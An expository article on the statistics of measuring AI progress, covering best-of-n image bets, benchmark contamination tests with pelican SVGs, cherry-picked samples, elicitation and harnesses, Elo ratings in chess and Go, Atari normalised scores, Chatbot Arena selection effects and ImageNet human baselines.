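If each image has a chance p of being right and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n images is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 7% and n = 10, this gives 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. A generator that gets a scene wrong 93 times in 100 has slightly better than even odds of passing it. If it does equally well on all five scenes, it has about a 53% chance of passing at least three, which is enough to win the bet.

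| Chance that one image is right | One scene passed in ten tries | Bet won, ten tries per scene | Bet won, one try per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 7% | 52% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

With ten tries, a rise in reliability from 2% to 20% turns a likely loss into a likely win. A rise from 20% to 100% changes the result much less, though it would matter more to anyone using the generator. The exact number of tries can also decide the outcome. In September 2022, Alexander judged that Google's PARTI generator had passed on two scenes, and noted that it got a third right on the eleventh image.

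The raters accepted nine of DALL-E 3's ten cats and two of its ten farmers, but the bet counts both scenes as passes and ignores the difference in success rate. If the true success rate for farmers was 20%, a repeat of the test would have produced no acceptable farmer about 11% of the time. Overall, the raters accepted 11 of the 50 images, or 22%. A generator with a 22% success rate on every scene would have won the bet more than 99% of the time, but DALL-E 3's successes were all in these two scenes.

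Ten tries also let a generator pass without understanding who should wear what. A generator that always drew a man, a factory, a cat and a top hat correctly, but put the hat on the man or the cat at random, would pass the cat scene 1,023 times out of 1,024. GPT-4o's first-try successes are therefore much better evidence than the bet required. If its success rate was the same on every scene, five successes in five single draws suggest a rate above 55%, at the 95% confidence level. Passing all five scenes with ten tries each would have suggested only a rate above about 8%.

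### What five prompts can settle

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for years that neural networks lack compositionality. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) attacked Alexander's first claim of victory, arguing that ten tries per question was far too generous, five questions were too few, and Alexander had computed no statistics. Alexander had also tested several generators and pointed to the best one, whose score could have been partly due to luck.

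Vitor, who had accepted the terms, later agreed that counting only the best image made the task too easy. He defended the bet as a way to make people state their intuitions as claims that could turn out false. In reply to Marcus, Alexander said he had claimed only "some evidence" for progress, and accepted that five examples can't support much certainty.

Marcus would have preferred Winoground, a benchmark with 1,600 items by his count. It pairs captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and the system has to match each caption with its picture. People got about 90% right, while none of the models in the original tests did much better than chance. Winoground covers many more cases than the bet, but it tests matching rather than drawing, so a good score wouldn't have shown that Imagen could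 draw a llama with a bell on its tail.

After GPT-4o succeeded, Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* but disputed that AI had mastered composition in images. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar scenes (contamination). Marcus also tried a new prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and GPT-4o failed four times in a row. It did correctly draw a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball.

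Alexander had found a failure too. He asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth, and GPT-4o didn't get everything right. OpenAI said in its launch post that the model could handle 10 to 20 objects, and this scene has about six, so the number of objects doesn't describe the limit well. Alexander thinks the remaining gap is one of degree. Marcus thinks it shows that the method lacks something, and he offered a new bet that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Both positions fit the results on the original five prompts. To tell whether GPT-4o had learned those scenes specially, a tester would have to compare its results on them with its results on many new scenes of similar difficulty.

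### A pelican on a bicycle

Dylan Castillo made this kind of comparison for another famous prompt. For several years, Willison has asked each major new language model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG. This format describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes and coordinates, so a model that can only write text can draw in it. The drawings became popular enough that people suspected developers of training their models for the prompt.

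In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison answered that the labs would get caught. If a model suddenly produced an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on other animals and vehicles, and a drop in quality would show that the developer had trained for the pelican. He added that even the best models' pelicans were still laughably bad, although he liked GPT-5's drawing, which had a complete bicycle and a pelican that was clearly pedalling.

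Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts. Seven models drew each combination three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings. Pelicans ranked sixth among the eight animals, bicycles ranked fifth among the six vehicles, and the famous pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd among the 48 combinations.

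These rankings don't settle much, because pelicans and bicycles may simply be hard to draw. Castillo therefore fitted a regression of the following form:

score = L + D + P + B + C + error.

L is the general drawing skill of the lab that made the model, and D is the difficulty of the combination, which is the same for every lab. P and B are the lab's extra skill with pelicans and with bicycles, and each applies only to drawings of that subject. C is any further skill the lab has with pelicans on bicycles, and applies only to that combination. Suppose a lab's drawings usually beat the average by 0.2 points, with another 0.1 for pelicans and 0.1 for bicycles. Without C, the regression predicts a lead of 0.4 for its pelicans on bicycles. If the actual lead is 0.9, C is 0.5, and special training becomes a plausible explanation.

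Castillo found no convincing case of this. The pelican effects ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points and the bicycle effects from −0.18 to +0.27. Only the largest bicycle effect, Gemini 3.5 Flash's +0.27, passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.022). Castillo tested three effects for each of seven labs, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests. The largest effect for the exact combination of pelican and bicycle was GLM-5.2's +0.35 (p = 0.12).

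The confidence intervals are wide, at about ±0.6 points on average, because each lab contributed only three pelicans on bicycles. GLM-5.2's p-value corresponds to an interval from roughly −0.1 to +0.8, so its developer may have done no special training, or may have gained most of a point on a five-point scale. The regression compares each lab with the average lab. If all seven had trained equally hard on Willison's prompt, D would have absorbed the improvement and every value of C would still be near zero. The low raw ranking is the only evidence against that possibility.

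All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but so did 81% of all the animals on bicycles and 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters, so the shared direction is weak evidence of a memorised composition. Castillo could not test whether labs had trained their models to draw animals on vehicles in general, which would improve results across the whole grid. He notes that Google DeepMind openly works on SVG drawing. He also didn't check whether the judging model would give the same drawing the same score twice.

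### Samples of text

Written samples need even more care, because a reader can't take in a hundred essays at a glance. The best-known early sample came with the launch of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, in February 2019. The prompt was about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes, and the model continued it as a news story. A label above the story listed ten tries.

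OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) was fairly open about the selection. It said that a good sample took "a few tries" and that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, while results on technical subjects could be poor. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had chosen the samples by hand but judged them "not too unrepresentative". When half of all samples are reasonable, ten tries almost always produce at least one, so readers of the unicorn story saw the model's better output, not its typical output.

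The settings matter as well as the number of tries. OpenAI used top-k sampling, in which the model chooses each token from the k most likely ones. Like truncation in image generators, this removes the strangest outputs but somewhat reduces variety. *An unmodified sample from 117M* (leogao2, 2019) presents the smallest GPT-2 model's continuation of the unicorn prompt and lists the settings. The program chose each token from the two most likely, kept eight candidate continuations in play, and penalized repetition. The sample is unmodified in the sense that nobody edited the text, but it doesn't show how the model writes by default.

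OpenAI later released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and settings it sampled. Others can draw random samples from a set that large and measure how often the model writes well.

### Lists of failures

Sceptics can choose samples too. In January 2020 Marcus published simple prompts that GPT-2 had continued badly. GPT-2 gave five as the total of two trophies plus another, and Creole as the language of people who grow up on the Greek island of Mykonos. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one example, GPT-3 generated "You are now dead" as the continuation of a story in which somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it.

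In 2022 Alexander ran many of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The new model correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked it. It scored 4.5 out of 6 on a selection from the second list. He also tried variations on the prompts to check that OpenAI hadn't added the published answers by hand. He concluded that each flaw Marcus names tends to disappear within a year or two, though he allowed that Marcus could still be right about what the models lack.

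In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he did not accept that they had begun to understand the world. He argued that it mattered whether the same kinds of failure persisted, not whether a later model failed again on the exact words he and Davis had tried. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so they had worked with about 150 examples run through somebody else's account.

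Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so Alexander couldn't have found any answers that had become worse. When Davis ran the complete set, he found a smaller improvement, and some answers that had been right were now wrong.

This kind of selection can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. If a tester asks it 100 questions, then repeats the 50 or so failures a year later, the unchanged model will get about half of them right. On six of those questions, it would get four or more right 34% of the time. This argument applies only if answers vary from one draw to the next, and it doesn't show that GPT-3 had failed to improve. But it makes a score of 4.5 out of 6 on old failures weak evidence of improvement. To compare two models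 fairly, a tester has to ask both the full set of questions.

Wording also affected the results. When Alexander gave the newer model the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", it continued with "Spanish", which Marcus's test would count as a mistake. When he asked for the most likely first language of somebody from Trenton, it answered English. Alexander suggested that the model was imitating real speech, in which Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English.

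Gwern's reply to lists of this kind was that samples can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. When a model fails a question, it may lack the knowledge, or the prompt may have led it to continue the text in some other way. A correct answer is weaker evidence when guessing is easy, since a model will eventually answer any yes-or-no question correctly if somebody keeps asking. Marcus compares the enthusiasm for AI to that for Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was watching its trainer for signs of when to stop stamping. A tester who rewords a question until the right answer appears may be giving the model similar help. For someone who wants to rely on the model, the share of ordinary wordings that get a correct answer matters more than whether any wording works.

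### How much a run of failures rules out

Although failures can't prove that an ability is absent, they can limit how often it appears under the conditions of the test. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who has seen no success in n tries can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, rounded up. After 100 tries without a success, the limit is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300.

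For small n, the approximation is too high, so it's better to solve the equation exactly. DALL-E 3 drew no acceptable llama in ten tries, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Marcus's four failures with the characters on a stage are consistent with a rate of up to 53%, and a single failure is consistent with up to 95%. Midjourney's 50 failures limit its average success rate across the five scenes to about 6%, so it's reasonable to say that it couldn't do the task as given.

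These limits apply only to the prompt and settings the tester used. A model that fails three hundred times with a bad prompt might still succeed with a good one.

### Elicitation and harnesses

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra computation that a tester uses to get a model's best performance. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which can raise scores without any change to the model, so a test that omits it can underestimate what the model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems. Each prompt began with a few solved examples. When the examples gave only questions and final answers, PaLM solved about 18% of the problems. When the examples also included the intermediate steps, PaLM wrote out its own steps and solved about 57%, roughly three times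 as many.

Better prompting doesn't help with everything. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" improved GPT-3's results on some benchmarks, so Marcus asked Davis to try it. Davis added the words to a question about when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3's output went through the burial and the birth of a new cow, and gave nine months as the answer.

An agent's score depends on the prompt and on the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and retries. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% on a second harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the text available to it as it works). If a chart used the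 first score for one release and the second for the next, it would show a 37-point gain even if the model had not changed.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the one to use when comparing the model with others on the same harness. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable software. Comparing it with another model's score on the Standard harness would be misleading, because that model might also do better with software designed for it.

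Several small handicaps can compound into a large one. If nine separate choices about a test each preserve 90% of a model's performance and their effects multiply, only 39% (0.9^9) remains. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) worked through such a chain for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They started from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 with strong elicitation and ended at 9.9% for a weak setup. The example is only illustrative, since they measured three of the nine steps and estimated the other six. Each measured step also switches to an older model, so the drop combines worse elicitation with worse models.

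### Studies that test outdated models

"Frontier Lag" is mainly an audit of academic papers. A study that tests an old model can be correct about that model, but readers may take its result to apply to AI at the time of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used a language model to extract details from the papers.

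To measure how outdated the models were, they used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available when the study ran. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had announced in May 2024.

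The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could read gave the date of their tests. For the rest, the researchers generally assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a delay of a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may be unusual, since medical studies give dates far more often than coding studies do, but the result suggests that the headline figure could be too high.

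Vague model names add more uncertainty. The researchers classified about 9% of the papers from 2025 as having tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, but most of these used only the name "ChatGPT", which the researchers took to mean GPT-3.5. Interpreting the name according to the date instead lowered the overall median to 9.01.

The papers often leave out details of the elicitation too. Of the full texts that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. A reader who reads that "AI fails" at some medical task may not be able to tell whether the study used a current model with reasoning or a two-year-old one without it.

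The audit did not support the suspicion that many of the negative findings are due to old models. After adjustment for field and year, papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, with a 95% interval that included zero. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

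## Ratings and normalised scores in games

Testing with games avoids most of the arguments about prompts and judging. In chess, the position on the board determines who has won, so nobody has to interpret the result. The rules of chess and Go also stayed the same while computers learned to play them, so a program from 1957 faced the same task as one from 2020. Chess also had a human baseline, because federations had been rating players for decades before programs could beat the best of them.

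### The Elo formula

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual rating system for chess. Every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. Player A's expected score in a game against player B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. If A is 200 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, and A expects 1/1.316, or 0.76. At 400 points, the power is 10^(−1) and A expects 1/1.1, or 0.91.

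After each game, the federation changes A's rating by K × (result − E_A), where K is a fixed number. If K is 20, a player gains about 15 points for beating somebody rated 200 points higher and about 5 for beating somebody rated 200 points lower.

The system has a unit of measurement, which a row of faces lacks. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 0.64 for beginners and champions alike, and the scale has no ceiling. Its zero is arbitrary, since adding 500 to everybody's rating would change no prediction. A program's rating is therefore comparable with a person's only if they have played each other or are linked by a chain of common opponents. A program that wins every game has no finite rating until an opponent beats or draws with it.

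### Five decades of chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is one of a series in which the research group dated programs' progress from beginner to champion. It uses 800 as a beginner's rating and 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, as the top of the human range. It takes a data point for 1984 from a blog post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*.

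| Year | Program | Rating | Average gain per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | – |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | best program in July | 3558 | 47 |

The 1957 rating is poorly supported because it comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for which AI Impacts could not find a source. The later ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a rating list of programs. They reflect improvements in both programs and hardware. The leading program of 2020 ran on a 3.6-gigahertz processor, with 900 times the clock speed of the 4-megahertz machine from 1984.

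On these figures, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human. Getting there from 1984, when they were rated a little above the average player's 1500, took 22 years. After passing the human record, they kept gaining points at a similar rate, so only the reference line on the chart shows where that record was.

The best-known date for computers overtaking humans at chess is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. That score corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, but six games are far too few to distinguish such a lead from zero. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006, when Rybka's rating passed both Kasparov's 2851 and Carlsen's later record.

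### Go and the crossing times

Progress in Go looks more sudden. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and concludes that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The early evidence consists of informed guesses, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. By 2011 the program Zen was a strong amateur. AlphaGo beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015, then Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion, but only 19 months to get from first beating a professional to beating the top-ranked player.

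computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots public games between leading programs and people with known ranks. Some of the jump in strength came from hardware. One event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015.

Neither of AlphaGo's matches against Lee and Ke was long enough to prove that it was the better player. Its four wins in five games against Lee correspond to a lead of about 240 Elo points, but the 95% interval runs from 160 points behind to more than 900 ahead. The match against Ke lasted only three games. Grace therefore adds an indirect argument. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that a new version had won 89 games out of 100 against the version that played Ke, which corresponds to a lead of 363 points. If the older version could win more than 11% of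 its games against Ke, it was less than 363 points behind him, and the new version was ahead of him. This assumes that rating differences add up, as they do in the Elo formula, but players' actual results don't always fit that assumption.

The series covers two other competitive games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) deals with checkers, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) deals with a video game of war and resource management.

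| Game | Beginner level | End of the range | Years | Evidence for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 | six draws with the world champion, who then withdrew because of illness |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | a rating above the human record |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | a win over the top-ranked player, and the indirect argument |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | a 5–0 win over a strong professional |

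The definitions of "beginner" and "top" differ from row to row. Korzekwa says the StarCraft result shows a high professional level, which is less than superhuman. StarCraft is weak evidence that crossings are getting faster, because the game came out in 1998 and a study from 2020 couldn't have recorded a crossing of more than 22 years. Some games also have a ceiling, such as draughts, where researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw.

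### Conditions on the Dota 2 and StarCraft II results

In chess, a program and a person choose from the same moves. Video games also test how fast a player can see and act, so the designers of a match between a person and a program have to decide how much of the program's natural speed advantage to allow.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz at StarCraft II in December 2018. Both sides played the same one of the game's three races, on a single map, although Korzekwa quotes DeepMind's statement that the matches took place "without any game restrictions". AlphaStar could also see everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. MaNa beat a version that had to move the camera. The speed of AlphaStar's commands is also disputed, and Korzekwa notes that it compares less well with people if it may not give commands faster than they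 can. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that a later version, which played all three races with a camera and a limit on its actions, ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server, though some people may still have been better.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Both teams chose from 17 heroes, while the full game had more than a hundred. The program received the state of the game as numbers instead of reading it off a screen. According to OpenAI, it had practised against itself for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, which is far more than the combined careers of all professional players. The win is evidence of what the method could achieve in this restricted version of the game with that much practice.

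A high rating in one game is also little evidence of skill at any other. OpenAI Five couldn't play chess, and even its Dota 2 result covered only the heroes allowed in the match. To make a more general claim, researchers needed a way to test the same method on many games.

### Atari and the human-normalised score

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested a program called DQN on 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. DQN used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its network to collect more reward, in this case points. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen and the score. The researchers used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so no single network could play all 49.

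Points in one Atari game have nothing to do with points in another, and most of the games have no second player to beat. The researchers therefore put each score on a common scale:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. If random play earns 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the agent 850, the agent's normalised score is 750/1,000, or 75%. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% or more as human level, and DQN reached that level on 29 games.

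The human scores came from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, without sound. The 100% line therefore represents a competent person who was still fairly new to the game. DQN had the equivalent of 38 days of practice on each game.

The range of possible normalised scores also differs between games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the tester −4,337 and perfect play −3,272, so no agent can score above 108%. In Beam Rider, the agent MuZero scored 27,469%. A summary of many games therefore depends heavily on the kind of average used, as an example with three invented agents shows.

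| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3,000% | 120% | 400% |
| Game 2 | 60% | 110% | 300% |
| Game 3 | 50% | 105% | 200% |
| Game 4 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| Game 5 | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Mean | 632% | 101% | 180% |
| Median | 50% | 105% | 200% |
| Mean, with each score capped at 100% | 52% | 94% | 60% |

Agent A has the highest mean because of one game, though it scores below the human on the other four. Agent C has the highest median, which would be the same if it had scored 190% in games 4 and 5, where it learned nothing. Agent B ranks first if scores are capped at the human level.

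*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. The agent learns strategies that range from seeking out unfamiliar situations to pursuing only points, and a controller picks the most useful one for each game. Seeking out unfamiliar situations helps in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point.

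| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 90% |

MuZero had a higher mean and median score than Agent57, yet did no better than random play in the game Venture. A chart of either average would have shown Agent57 as a step backwards. Agent57 reached the maximum capped mean, so a chart of that measure can't show any later progress.

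Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human benchmark, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Scores depend greatly on the number of training frames. In Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 points after 1 billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion, according to a table in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which presents a successor that learns from much less play.

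### World records as the baseline

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) set 100% at the human world record instead of the tester's score. They found records for 58 games, with a median of about 4,400% on the old scale. Their agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.1% on the new scale and beat the record in four games.

The two baselines are consistent, because Rainbow-IQN can outscore the tester and still be far below the record. If the median record is 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score, the tester gets only about 2.3% on the new scale in the median game. The term "superhuman" is therefore appropriate only if the reader knows which human is being used for comparison.

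Record holders also played for hours, while researchers usually stopped an agent after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies and its score grows with the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives six times the score of a 5-minute one. An Atari game also responds identically to identical inputs, so an agent can memorise a sequence of moves. To prevent this, Toromanoff and colleagues made the console repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, following an earlier proposal. Under this and other stricter rules, the median score of Rainbow, an existing agent, fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of the way to the record. This loss of 1.6 points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules, so a change in test conditions could offset several years of apparent progress.

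### How few runs mislead

Training the same agent twice gives different results, because chance affects its starting parameters and the actions it tries. Researchers seldom repeat the training often enough to average this out. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that five runs on each of 50 or so games can take more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. They examined Atari 100k, a version of the benchmark with 26 games and only two to three hours of practice on each. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew small groups of runs at random to see what a typical paper might have reported.

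The medians varied so much that the algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures rank OTR higher. Reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs, but most papers on this benchmark had used three or five. Even with 100 runs on each side, an algorithm compared with itself could appear 20% better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues warn that ignoring this uncertainty gives "a false impression of fast scientific progress". They recommend reporting an interval with every result and using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. One outlying game can't dominate this mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median.

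Some papers also reported the best score during training instead of the score at the end. This practice accounts for much of the apparent gain of two later algorithms over DER. Badia and colleagues also used the best score for Agent57, but they averaged six runs first.

### Chatbot arenas

A conversation has no rules for winning, but a person can choose the better of two answers. Chatbot Arena, which academic researchers launched in 2023, works this way. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

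e^(b_i) / (e^(b_i) + e^(b_j)).

Multiplying each strength b by 400/ln 10, or about 174, turns this into the Elo formula. The main difference is that Elo ratings change after every game, because people improve, while the Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes together, which suits models that stay the same.

A new leader rated 100 points above the old one should win about 64% of the votes between them. It may do so without being right more often, because users may prefer its tone or layout, and on an easy prompt both answers may be correct. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

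*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that the arena treated developers unequally. A few could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google's and OpenAI's models together took part in an estimated 40% of the comparisons, which gave these companies more prompts and votes to learn from. The site had also quietly retired 205 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that leaves early has votes only on older prompts and against older opponents, so its rating is harder to compare with a newer model's.

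Luck alone raises the best of many scores, as it does with a record line. For ten equally good versions, each scored with a standard error of 10 points, the gain is about 15 points on average. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger gain of about 100 points for ten versions. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain that large requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, so most of it would have to come from real differences between versions. A developer that releases its best version deserves the higher rating, but the rating is misleading if the public gets a different version. In April 2025, for example, Meta's entry in the arena was an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the model people could download.

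The study also estimates how much the extra data helps. Raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from arena prompts. That corresponds to about 205 rating points, but ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the gain with human voters could differ. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and they disclosed this. They asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions a developer can test at once.

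The operators, by then known as LMArena, disputed the findings. They said that a developer who submits more versions than a rival isn't treating the rival unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. These replies address the complaint about fairness better than the statistical one, since a discarded score affects how far readers should trust the published one. LMArena became a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks.

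## Benchmark curves and the human baseline

A benchmark uses a program to mark every model's answers to the same questions against an answer key, rather than relying on voters or opponents. Scores from different years should therefore be comparable, and anyone can plot them as a curve. Most progress charts show such curves, often with a horizontal line for human performance. These charts can mislead if the answer key contains errors, the human line rests on weak evidence or the benchmarks are poorly chosen.

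### ImageNet's error curve

The ImageNet contest ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of the five classes a program names matches the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the results of the first five contests. The table gives the winners among teams that trained only on the pictures the contest supplied.

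| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |

People often describe the 2012 result as a fall from 26% to 15%. The lower figure, 15.3%, belongs to a version of AlexNet trained on extra images. Without the extra images, the error was 16.4%, which is still far too large an improvement to be due to chance. The runner-up that year scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so without AlexNet the curve would have been flat. The organisers also changed some of the classes in 2011 and again in 2012, so only the results from 2012 onwards come from the same test.

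The error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but GoogLeNet removed a larger share of the remaining errors in 2014, so which year looks most dramatic depends on the scale. The winner of the last contest, in 2017, had an error rate of 2.25%.

Most later charts, including Our World in Data's *ImageNet*, use top-1 accuracy, which gives the program one guess instead of five. Stanford HAI put the best top-1 accuracy at 91% in 2021 and reported a gain of only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. GoogLeNet's top-5 error of 6.7% in 2014 is a top-5 accuracy of 93.3%, so a chart that mistakenly joined the top-5 and top-1 series would show image recognition getting worse between 2014 and 2021.

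### One annotator's 5.1%

The human line on ImageNet charts is usually at 5.1%, the error rate of one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a picture beside the names of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs for each. The annotator practised on 500 images, then chose five classes for each of 1,500 test images. At about a minute per image, the test alone took about 25 hours.

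A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong. In nearly half of those mistakes, the annotator had overlooked the right class on the list. GoogLeNet had a higher error rate than the first annotator on the first set of images, at 6.8%, but a lower one than the second annotator on the second set, at 5.8%.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result to surpass humans on this test. The margin of 0.16 points is two or three images in 1,500. Sampling error alone gives the human figure a 95% interval from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so the result doesn't establish that the network was better than even this one annotator. He and colleagues cautioned that it did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

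The date of the crossing depends on which annotator sets the human baseline. The 2013 winner, with an error of 11.7%, was already level with the second annotator. On the 204 images that both annotators labeled, human error falls to 2.4% if an image counts as correct when either of them got it right. The contest winners didn't get below that until 2017. This pooled score overstates human accuracy, since a real pair would have to decide whose answer to submit.

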